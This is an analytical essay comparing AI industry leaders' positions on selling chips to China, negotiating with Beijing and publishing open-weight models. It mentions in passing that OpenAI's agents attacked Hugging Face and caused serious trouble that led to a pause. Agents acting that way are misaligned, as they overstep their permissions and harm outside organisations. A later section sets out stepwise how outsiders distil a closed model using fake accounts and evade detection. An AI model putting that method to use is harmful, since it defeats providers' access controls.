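The leaders most worried about AI also most want to talk to China. Amodei wrote in his September essay that pacing the whole world's AI development "will require cooperation with China". According to the Associated Press, he told CBS that the United States and China could set a speed limit on AI progress in the longer term, though he thought this would probably be very difficult. At Davos, Hassabis called cooperation on safety standards between countries such as the United States and China "vitally needed", Observer reported. Altman goes further than either, saying that a deal should be easy.

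Musk was interested in such talks before most of his rivals. After visiting China in 2023, he said he had warned officials there that a superintelligence built in China could threaten the government's hold on power. That July he told U.S. Representatives Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher that he thought China would be willing to join an international framework for AI. He also acknowledged that he had vested interests in the country.

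The table gives each leader's answer to the four questions, using the company's conduct where that is the best evidence. A blank cell doesn't mean the leader has no view. The table omits Brockman, Suleyman and Andreessen because all their cells would be blank.

| Leader | Sell China chips? | Let Chinese firms use American models? | Do business in China? | Negotiate limits with Beijing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
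| Amodei | No: his 2026 essay opposed selling powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, Stan reports. | No: Anthropic bars companies with majority Chinese ownership anywhere. | No: he accepted a loss of sales that TRT World puts in the hundreds of millions. | Yes: he wants a joint speed limit in the longer term, the Associated Press reports. |
| Altman | No: Lehane asked for strict controls to continue in 2025. | No: OpenAI's products are unavailable in China, according to RTÉ. | | Yes: he told Fortune in 2026 that a deal could fit on one page. |
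| Hassabis | | | | Yes: he called cooperation on safety standards "vitally needed", according to Observer. |
| Huang | Yes: Nvidia favours some exports, the Associated Press reports. | In effect: he supports open-weight models, according to Axios. | Yes: he travelled to Beijing with Trump in May 2026, Fox Business reports. | |
| Musk | | | Yes: Tesla's 2024 annual report attributes about a fifth of its revenue to China. | Probably: Chan writes that he voiced support for Amodei's plan to slow down collectively. |
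| Zuckerberg | | In effect: his 2024 essay said that closing models wouldn't keep them from China. | Yes: he said at Georgetown in 2019 that he had tried to bring Facebook there. | |
| Nadella | | Partly: Microsoft said in 2024 that eligible Chinese customers could use OpenAI's models through Azure. | Yes: Smith told Congress in 2024 that China supplied about 1.5% of Microsoft's revenue. | |

### A grid of risk and China

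A simpler way to group leaders is by whether they worry about existential risk and whether they are strict or lenient towards China. "Strict" here means wanting to deny China technology, and "lenient" means preferring trade or cooperation.

| | Strict towards China | Lenient towards China |
|---|---|---|
| **Worried about existential risk** | Amodei | Hassabis |
| **Not worried** | | Huang, Zuckerberg |

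Amodei and Huang fit easily into opposite corners of the grid. The box for China hawks who think talk of extinction is silly is empty.

The evidence for the other two placements is weaker. Hassabis counts as lenient only because he wants cooperation on safety. According to Alberto, he also expressed support for Amodei's September plan, and if he supports its chip restrictions too, he belongs in Amodei's box. Zuckerberg counts as lenient because he supports open models and tried in the past to enter China, but neither shows what he thinks about selling chips.

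Even Amodei's place in the grid depends on its second question being about technology, such as chips. If it were about negotiation, he would move into the same box as Hassabis. He wants democracies to keep a lead over China that is "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, and he also wants China to agree to slow down. He sees no contradiction because he thinks both would reduce danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) repeats his warning against both rushing and leaving AI to authoritarian powers. On that view, a lead over China gives democracies room to be careful, and an agreement would give them more.

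Beijing may not accept the combination. Amodei's essay also called for cooperation with China, but the Chinese foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", the Associated Press reported, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

Musk is hard to place for a different reason. His estimate of up to a 20% chance of disaster puts him in the top row, but Tesla's Shanghai factory doesn't show which column he belongs in. With so much at stake there, he has a reason to avoid offending the Chinese government whatever he thinks about export controls on chips. Putting him in the right-hand column because of the factory would confuse his vulnerability to Beijing with the policy he wants from Washington.

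### How Altman's position on China has changed

The grid also cannot show change, and Altman's emphasis has changed more than anyone's. In July 2024 he wrote in The Washington Post that the world had to choose between a democratic AI led by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian one, and that "there is no third option". He warned that authoritarian governments, if they took the lead, would make companies hand over user data and build new cyberweapons (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*). He told Axios (2024) that the democratic world needed "to win here".

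Most of the proposals in Altman's 2024 article were about staying ahead of China. He wanted better security against the theft of models, many more data centres and power plants, and clear rules on chip exports and foreign investment. His last proposal was for new international bodies to set norms, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He wrote that this would require the United States "to engage with China and maintain an ongoing dialogue". He therefore favoured talks with China, but gave them only one sentence near the end of the article.

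OpenAI's submission of March 2025 left out the talks. That January, the Biden administration had issued the diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could buy American AI chips. Lehane proposed keeping the tiers and adding more countries to the top one. China and a few of its partners would stay in the bottom tier and be barred from using "democratic AI systems" at all. He suggested extending chip controls to the advanced chips needed for running models at scale and for reinforcement learning (a kind of training by trial and error), and to components for making chips and data centres. He also wanted the United States to coordinate a worldwide ban on Huawei's AI chips.

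Lehane also brought China into almost every other request. He argued that state AI laws would help China because American officials could enforce them more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. He wrote that the race was "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted books and articles and American developers couldn't. The submission mentions the risk of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but not extinction or losing control of AI. Based on this document alone, OpenAI would go in the grid's empty box.

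Fourteen months later, Lehane made a different case. In May 2026, as Trump arrived in Beijing, Lehane told reporters that OpenAI would support a US-led global AI body that included China, Fox Business reported. He suggested building it by linking the government institutes that test AI models in various countries. Altman had proposed much the same idea in his 2024 article, along with an investment fund for countries that committed to "democratic AI protocols".

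By September, Altman was talking about a deal between Trump and Xi Jinping, China's leader. He said in an interview that the two men would win the Nobel Peace Prize together if they made one (described in Ma, 2026, *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*). Altman thought the deal could fit on one page. Both countries would agree on rules for development, testing and monitoring that developers had to meet before going further, and either the two governments or an international body would check compliance. He didn't think banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, would be enough. The agreement would also have to stop one country from "running away" with too much power.

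The deal he described in 2026 comes close to the third option he had ruled out in 2024. His earlier article offered a choice of which side would win, whereas this deal was meant to stop either side from winning outright. Ten days later, OpenAI proposed international safety standards (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways*). The next day, one of its executives was "cautiously optimistic" about the US working with China (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China*).

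Altman's fear of his own technology may explain some of this. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, he said that neither country should risk losing control of AI to beat the other. But Lehane had called for including China two months before the attack, so fear prompted by it can't be the whole explanation.

The audience had changed too. The 2025 submission opened by quoting Trump's order on sustaining America's "global dominance" in AI, and Lehane wrote it for officials looking for ways to achieve that. In September 2026, Trump was about to host Xi in Washington and had often said he deserved a Nobel Peace Prize. Both times, OpenAI presented its proposal as a way for Trump to get something he already wanted.

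Altman also seems to support negotiation now while keeping his earlier position. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI still restricted access to its models in China in September 2026 and, like Anthropic, had said protecting America's lead was a matter of national security. That puts him close to Amodei, who also wants America to stay ahead of China while persuading China to slow down.

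## Whether to withhold advanced chips from China or sell them

Amodei and Huang both want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. Amodei expects chip sales to shrink the American lead, while Huang expects a ban to shrink it in the long run by strengthening Chinese chipmakers. Events in 2025 and 2026 have tested some of the predictions on which these arguments depend.

### Amodei's argument for withholding chips

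Set out in steps, Amodei's argument is:

1. The amount of compute a developer has limits how capable its models can be.
2. Export controls limit how much compute Chinese developers can get.
3. The resulting American lead gives people time to make AI safe.
4. Those who hold the lead will use the time for safety.

The part about compute comes from Amodei's January 2025 essay on DeepSeek. He wrote that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance more cheaply, but usually spend the savings on stronger models. He thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. In his view, if China couldn't get that many chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while.

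In the essay, Amodei wanted democracies to stay ahead, and he suggested that a temporary lead could become a lasting one because AI systems will help build better AI systems. He didn't present the lead mainly as time to work on safety. He made that connection at Davos a year later. Developers couldn't slow down, he said, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, and looser chip rules left less time to understand the risks, Observer reported.

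At Davos he also called the plan to sell H200s "crazy", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). His comparison with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea is fair in that a company's profit is a poor reason to sell something that could do enormous harm. But unlike nuclear weapons, chips also have ordinary commercial uses, and Chinese companies can use them to recommend videos or answer customers' questions. Centrifuges, which can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, are a closer comparison. North Korea is also an awkward example, because it built nuclear weapons despite years of sanctions. Amodei could reply that sanctions slowed the programme, and that he claims only that chip controls would slow China too.

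### Huang's argument for selling them

Huang's argument can be set out in the same way:

1. China will get the compute it needs whether or not American companies supply it.
2. A ban gives Huawei a home market without American competitors, where it can grow strong enough to compete abroad.
3. Developers who build on American chips come to depend on them, which gives the United States influence.
4. Lost sales leave American companies with less money for research.

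Huang's statement to two House committees on 1 December 2026 focused on Huawei and American influence. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he wrote, referring to the mobile networks for which Huawei became a leading supplier. IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'* reports that he wanted the world's AI infrastructure built on American technology, partly to give Washington more say over technical standards. The chip industry commonly makes the point about research, and Huang seems to imply it when he complains about lost sales. In April he said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

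Huang accepts some limits. He told the committees that national security must set the boundaries, and that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. But he would allow more sales than the government has. Mathur (2026) reports in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* that Nvidia asked to sell China its Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200, and the administration did not agree.

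Several officials adopted his argument. In July 2025, when the government agreed to let Nvidia sell China a weaker chip called the H20, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the idea was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the United States shouldn't hand Huawei the whole Chinese market. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, said in January 2026 that selling the H200 under conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

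The administration was not united. China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) mentions reports that Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent disagreed over chip exports. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping the American lead.

Amodei answered the point about addiction in his January 2026 essay. According to AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), he wrote that China was determined to build its own chip industry whatever America did, that this would take many years, and that American chips would give it "a big boost during that time".

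### How much compute reaches China

Chinese factories make far fewer AI chips than Chinese developers could use. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, though he warned against taking much comfort in that. In December, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, assumed much higher output but still expected Huawei's chips to provide only about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026.

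The Chinese chips are also worse. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but went back to Nvidia's after persistent problems. Independent analysts, including the research group Epoch AI, generally put China's best AI chips three to five years behind American ones, according to Voice of America's *Керівник Nvidia відповів на питання сенаторів США про свій роман*.

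Smugglers also took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, according to an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, another think tank. Smuggling hardly matters at the low end of that range but rivals Huawei's output at the high end.

For most of this period, Huang denied that AI chips were being diverted. In May 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and that November he said Nvidia had tested data centres around the world and found none, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reported that on 1 December 2026 he acknowledged to House members that some American AI chips had reached China against the rules, but did not say that any were Nvidia's. Two days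 later he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

Lawmakers had been asking about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. A Reuters investigation, described by More in *'America must win AI race'*, reported that Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in contracts involving Nvidia hardware that American rules keep out of China. The contracts don't show where the hardware ended up. But *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Blackwell chips turned up in late November in a Shanghai data centre linked to a former Megaspeed executive. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang says that to the best of his knowledge it diverted nothing to China.

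Chinese developers can also rent chips located abroad. At the Senate hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that they were doing so in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). In November 2026 the government barred advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that this might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

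Nvidia's licensed sales of H200s and related chips to China came to $2.4 billion in its latest quarter, or just under $10 billion a year at that rate. If Jefferies's forecast is even roughly right, data centres outside China that could serve Chinese customers were buying several times as much. These data centres might also serve other customers, so the forecast doesn't measure China's own use.

Huang is therefore partly right that China gets compute anyway, but much of it comes from American chips. That weakens his case for selling more, because Washington could respond by closing the gaps in its rules. Smuggling was also his best evidence that a ban was useless, but he could hardly cite it while denying that it happened.

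### How far behind a shortage of compute leaves China

A compute advantage can be roughly converted into years. Suppose the compute used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year, and a Chinese developer always has 1/r of the leading American developer's compute. (Epoch AI estimated growth of four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024.) To reach the compute the American developer has today, the Chinese developer must multiply its own by r, which takes ln(r)/ln(5) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

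The Chinese developer is about five months behind with half the leader's compute, exactly one year behind with a fifth, and about 17 months behind with a tenth. Tightening controls therefore has diminishing returns. Cutting the developer from a fifth of the leader's compute to a tenth halves its chips but adds only about five months to the lag.

The calculation assumes that equal compute produces equal models, but methods also improve. Researchers at Epoch AI found in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, or falling nearly threefold each year. If the Chinese developer learns the new methods as soon as the American one, it can match last year's American model with about a third of the compute that model used. The lag then becomes ln(r)/ln(15) years, because better methods multiply the effect of growing compute.

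| American advantage in compute | Lag from compute alone | Lag if both sides have the same methods |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 5 months | 3 months |
| 5 to 1 | 12 months | 7 months |
| 10 to 1 | 17 months | 10 months |

Most measured gaps are closer to the right-hand column, unless China has far more compute than its own factories supply. In January 2025 Amodei judged DeepSeek's model close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older, according to Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*. A year later Epoch AI put the average gap since 2023 at seven months and the range at four to fourteen. In December 2026 Voice of America still described Chinese models as only months behind, although Chinese chips were years behind.

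It is hard to infer the effect of export controls from these gaps. A gap of 7 to 10 months fits an American compute advantage of about 3 to 1 if compute is all that matters, or between 5 and 10 to 1 if both sides have the same methods. So a small gap between models doesn't prove that the controls have failed to limit China's compute.

Distillation further complicates the comparison because it helps a developer catch up with fewer chips. It probably helps less with getting ahead, since somebody has to build the stronger model first. Theft could close the gap at once. In *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objects that China could steal the first superhuman models almost immediately. The commenter adds that Amodei could reply that China probably wouldn't have enough compute to run them on a competitive scale. Tests of a single model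 don't measure the advantage of running more copies, which would matter a great deal if millions of them were doing research.

A shortage of chips can also make engineers more inventive. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may be speeding up China's progress for this reason. This is plausible, but once Chinese developers publish a more efficient method, American developers can use it on more chips.

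One of Amodei's predictions has held up poorly. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes him writing in January 2025 that the industry was at a "crossover point", where several companies could temporarily build good reasoning models, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as developers spent more on training. Eighteen months later, Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Amodei could blame gaps in the export controls, and Voice of America cites Eric Schmidt's view that access to American chips helped Chinese models catch up. That would support Amodei's claim that compute matters, but it would also mean that the controls delayed Chinese developers less than he expected.

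### Whether a ban builds up Huawei

Huang is right that Huawei would like to have the Chinese market to itself, but Beijing has been giving Huawei much of that market even when Washington allowed Nvidia to compete. The United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia then told American regulators in August 2026 that the Chinese government had "restricted" the sales, AsiaOne reported. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express.

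China did accept some of the chips. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the preceding months. Beijing may have been letting in enough for urgent work while reserving the remaining demand for Chinese suppliers. If so, allowing sales gave Chinese developers some extra compute but didn't take the market from Huawei.

Huang could reply that Beijing learned to do this from American policy. He says Nvidia had 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, and Chinese companies might have kept buying its chips without them. But the Chinese government set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014 and made self-sufficiency in chips a goal in 2015, well before the United States restricted AI chips in 2022. This fits Amodei's view that China would build its own industry in any case.

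The comparison with 5G doesn't help Huang much either, because an export ban didn't create Huawei's position in that market. Huawei became a leading supplier of network equipment while it could still buy American components, and the United States had no large manufacturer of that equipment.

Huang's argument also assumes that Huawei mainly lacks customers. Kessler's and McGuire's figures suggest that it mainly lacks the capacity to make enough good chips. More demand would give Huawei money and feedback from users, but it would still need advanced machines to expand. Withholding chipmaking equipment as well as chips, as Anthropic proposes, therefore answers Huang better than a ban on chips alone, which would leave Huawei free to buy those machines.

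### What Nvidia loses without China

Nvidia's accounts give little support to the claim that losing China slows American research. The $2.4 billion of licensed sales was about 2% of its revenue for the quarter, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Nvidia stopped those shipments in November without giving a reason. It still forecast that revenue would rise from $115.8 billion to about $130 billion the next quarter, without any data-centre sales to China. Its quarterly profit had more than doubled in a year to $65.3 billion.

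A fair test should also count the sales Nvidia might have made without restrictions. In 2025 Huang described China as a $50 billion market. Winning all of it would have added about a tenth to Nvidia's annual revenue at its late-2026 rate. The extra money would not necessarily have sped up American research, because Nvidia already earned far more than it needed to pay its engineers.

The shortage of chips weakens the argument further. Colette Kress, who ran Nvidia during Huang's brief absence, said that the new rule on foreign data centres would not affect total revenue because other customers were waiting for the same chips, The Vanguard USA reported. While the shortage lasts, Nvidia can sell chips withheld from China to other customers. If demand elsewhere collapsed, Nvidia might need Chinese customers to fund its next generation of chips, and Huang's argument would be stronger.

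### Whether anyone will use the lead for safety

Amodei's argument is weakest at its last step. Export controls restrict Nvidia and its customers, but they don't require Anthropic, OpenAI or Google to do anything with the time gained. An American developer that slows down may lose customers to another American developer well before a Chinese one catches up. American companies still raced one another when Chinese models were an average of seven months behind.

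AI companies have sometimes paused, as OpenAI did with some of its most advanced work in September 2026. A larger lead over China might make such pauses easier to defend. But OpenAI paused after its own agents had caused serious trouble, so its decision is better evidence that incidents make companies cautious than that a lead would.

Amodei's 2025 essay describes another use for a lead. If AI systems help build better ones, whoever is ahead has a reason to go faster and make the lead permanent. A government worried about China might prefer this to spending the time it gains from a lead on safety tests.

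Amodei's other proposals could make the safety argument for chip controls work. Mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models would force developers to use some of their lead for safety work. Pacing would also turn the same chip advantage into a longer lead. If training compute only doubled each year, a 5-to-1 advantage would give a lead of about 28 months by the compute-only calculation, rather than 12. Someone who doubts that Washington will adopt such rules has much less reason to support chip controls on safety grounds. They could still support them because they want democracies to have the strongest AI, which was Amodei's main argument in 2025.

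### Whether dependence on American chips gives influence

The corresponding weak point in Huang's argument is the inference that dependence on American chips would give Washington influence. It has done so before, most clearly over the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, after finding that it had lied about punishing staff involved in illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. Within weeks ZTE said it had stopped its main operations. To get the ban lifted, it paid a $1 billion fine, replaced its board and accepted American-appointed compliance monitors.

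In 2025 the US government also used China's dependence on American chip-design software as leverage. It stopped sales of the software to China in May, then allowed them again in July as part of a deal in which China eased its limits on exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need.

In both cases, sales created the dependence, but the United States got its way by using export controls to cut off supplies. If it had promised never to restrict chips, it would have had nothing to threaten ZTE with. These cases therefore support selling chips under rules that Washington can tighten, which is close to what Huang now says he wants, but they don't support giving up the controls.

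The threat of a cutoff also gets weaker with use. In 2020 the United States stopped TSMC from making Huawei's most advanced chips. Huawei's phone business shrank badly, but in 2023 the company released a phone with an advanced processor made in China. In the AsiaOne report, the financier Louis-Vincent Gave compares Nvidia's approach to that of a drug dealer who hooks a customer to gain power over them, but Beijing has already seen how the United States can use that kind of dependence.

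Huang himself has made the same point. CBS News reported that when he was asked in July 2025 whether Nvidia's chips might strengthen the Chinese military, he said there was no need to worry, because the military "simply can't rely on" technology that the United States could restrict at any time. If that reasoning holds for the military, the Chinese government also has a reason to keep its leading AI companies from relying on American chips.

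A milder kind of influence comes from habit. Programmers who have spent years writing code for CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its chips, find it hard to switch. That helps Nvidia keep its customers and may lead other companies to design products around American technology. But this reliance wouldn't give Washington a say over how a Chinese developer tests a model or what the Chinese military does with it. None of the officials who adopted Huang's argument has pointed to a case where Chinese reliance on Nvidia produced that kind of control.

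## Whether to publish powerful models openly

Company leaders disagree about existential risk and about China, and both disagreements bear on whether to publish open-weight models. Because developers can't recall a published model or stop users from removing its safeguards, people who fear powerful AI have reason to keep the strongest models closed. But programmers and companies around the world build on the models they can download. People who fear Chinese influence therefore have reason to want American developers to publish their models.

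The choice became urgent on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, unveiled Kimi K3 and promised to publish its full weights on 27 July. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reported that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several tests and trailed only the flagship models of Anthropic and OpenAI. American officials soon accused Moonshot of using distillation to reach that level.

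### How distillation works

A developer that wants to copy a closed model's abilities goes through roughly these steps:

1. It opens accounts with the model's owner, or many fake ones if the owner bars it.
2. It sends the model a very large number of questions covering the skills it wants, such as repairing software.
3. It saves the answers, with any reasoning the model shows, and throws out bad ones, such as code that doesn't run.
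4. It trains its own model to predict the saved answers piece by piece, until that model answers new questions in a similar way.
5. It tests the result and sends more questions wherever its model is still weak.

Developers also distil their own models, and they can do it better than an outsider. Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is". The large model might give "Canberra" a probability of 90%, "Sydney" 7% and all other words together 3%. An outsider normally sees only "Canberra". The owner sees all the probabilities and can train a small model to match them. The training minimises the sum of p × ln(p/q) over every possible next word, where p is the large model's probability and q is the small one's. The sum is zero only when the two models' probabilities are identical. Meta used this method in the first phase of training Muse Glimmer, a small model distilled from its larger Muse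 Spark, according to DataNorth AI's *Meta releases Muse Glimmer*.

Outsiders can also collect only a limited amount of text from a model. Hamit (2026) reported in *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* that Anthropic has accused Moonshot of using fake accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. If each answer were 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, the total would be 3.4 billion tokens. A large model may train on 20 trillion, so the answers would make up less than 0.02 per cent of its training text. Copying on this scale can't supply most of a model's knowledge. It helps more late in training, when the model already has that knowledge and is learning how to work through a problem.

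### The accusation against Moonshot

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the government had "information" that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between several ways of accessing American models to avoid detection, according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. He also said the company had obtained restricted Nvidia chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. A watermark is a pattern that a developer plants in its model's output to trace copies.

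The public evidence was thinner. A screenshot showed K3 introducing itself as Claude, and The Insider reported that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, had found that K3 did this in a significant share of its answers. Anthropic's figure of 3.4 million exchanges is evidence of a motive and a method, but Anthropic published it in February, months before K3 appeared.

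Moonshot had already denied copying. On 21 July Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, told reporters that K3's gains came from its own design. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that he credited a training method that he said halves the cost of reaching a given performance, a more efficient way of handling long texts, and a change in how the model's layers pass information to one another. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called Kratsios's claims "entirely unfounded", according to AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*.

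Some outsiders also doubted the distillation claims. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw a lack of evidence for distillation. Hamit cited experts who doubted that Fable could be the main source of K3's abilities, because the two models launched so close together. 李 reported that even Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and publicly attacked K3, accepted that distillation couldn't account for its performance.

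Both sides could be partly right, because Moonshot may have designed an original model and still trained it on Claude's answers in the final stages. K3 tends to call itself Claude, which suggests that its training data included some of Claude's output. But the internet contains a lot of Claude-generated text, so this doesn't prove that Moonshot collected Claude's answers covertly, that they came from Fable, or that they helped much. The watermarks could be better evidence if officials published them.

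### The open letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July, 25 companies published a letter asking Washington not to restrict open models. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) credits Microsoft with organising it, and Nvidia's Huang promoted it in his first post on X. The other early signatories included Meta, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, none of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, and the letter appeared four days after reports that the administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models.

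The signatories mainly argued that open models let small firms and universities use AI cheaply, keep customers from being locked into one supplier, and let many researchers look for flaws. The full text, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), concedes that open weights "carry real and distinct risks". It also defends distillation as a common technique and asks the government to deal with unlawful copying through narrower legal measures. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, including Google, Amazon and SpaceX.

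OpenAI also signed, after first staying out. Days earlier, its spokesperson had called for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly and manage their risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The two positions are compatible, since the signatories favour evaluation and object only to "premature restrictions". Signing committed OpenAI to little, because the word "premature" leaves it free to support restrictions later.

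Anthropic didn't sign. In a statement published on 27 July, Amodei said that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build the strongest AI, whether open or closed. He said the most dangerous model might be a secret one that only the Chinese army and security services could use. He therefore asked for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on large-scale distillation. His second fear was misuse. He argued that a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would do little to prevent it, because the ban would be unlikely to cover terrorists. Instead, he wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with China taking part.

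Amodei and the signatories disagree mainly about when a government should act. He wants tests before release, while they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". A company can withdraw a closed model after the first demonstrated harm, but by then thousands of people may already have copied an open one.

### How Zuckerberg's position has changed

Zuckerberg has changed his position on openness more than once. In July 2024, he presented Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as the first open model at the frontier (Zuckerberg, 2024, *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*). He said that year that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future", partly because it would keep power out of the hands of a few companies (Fortune, 2025). A year later, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because superintelligence brought new risks (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg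 says Meta needs to be 'careful'*).

In 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model and seemed to have given up on open ones, as *Zuckerberg's manifesto* (TechTarget) noted. Then on 10 August it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, which can run on a laptop, with a long essay by Zuckerberg in favour of openness. *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* (CNA) reported that on 15 October Meta published an open-weight version of Muse Spark, with 816 billion parameters.

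Publishing Glimmer was consistent with Zuckerberg's caution in 2025, since Meta had rated its biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks as moderate or lower, according to DataNorth AI. Publishing Spark went further. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that Meta may be returning to openness to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Zuckerberg gave much the same reason for openness in 2026 as in 2024, but Meta kept its best model closed in between.

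Meta's August essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, bases its case on a balance of power. Zuckerberg writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. He thinks the same applies to hacking, business and control of AI itself. He therefore wants many AI systems that serve different people and check one another, and he thinks no single superintelligence could be good for everyone.

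He therefore proposes letting Americans use foreign open models, loosening the rules on training data that he says hold American developers back, and protecting the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". But he also calls chip export controls successful and wants to keep them. He sides with Amodei against Huang on chips, which makes him stricter towards China than his support for open models suggests. Judged on chips alone, he would belong in the box left empty in the earlier grid, for leaders who aren't worried about extinction but want to deny China technology.

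Critics of the essay reject its premise. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path leads to "human replacement and disempowerment", and he wants governments to arrange a pause. Spreading superintelligence widely prevents one person from controlling it, but people may be unable to control it at all.

### Whether openness helps defenders more than attackers

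Supporters of open weights point to open-source software, which has become more secure because many people find and fix its flaws. Zuckerberg writes that Hugging Face used widely available open models to patch its systems during the security incident that summer. A company under attack may not want to send its private data to an outside AI provider, and a closed model may refuse to analyse malicious code. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists authorised security testing and work with sensitive data among the legitimate uses of open models.

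The comparison with software holds for preventing accidents but not for stopping criminals. When someone finds a flaw in a program, its maintainers publish a better version, and users have every reason to install it. People who want a safer AI model will likewise switch to a version with better safeguards, but someone who wants a model for an attack will keep the version without them.

In cybersecurity, much depends on who moves first. An attacker needs only one unrepaired system, while defenders have to find the flaw, write a repair and get it installed everywhere. AI speeds up the first two steps much more than the third. A hospital that updates its computers once a year stays exposed for most of that year, however good the repair is. Zuckerberg seems to recognise this, and proposes giving the government unfinished versions of new models so that engineers can fix critical systems before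 everyone else gets access. That is sensible, but it works by giving defenders a head start, which they would not have if everyone got access at the same time.

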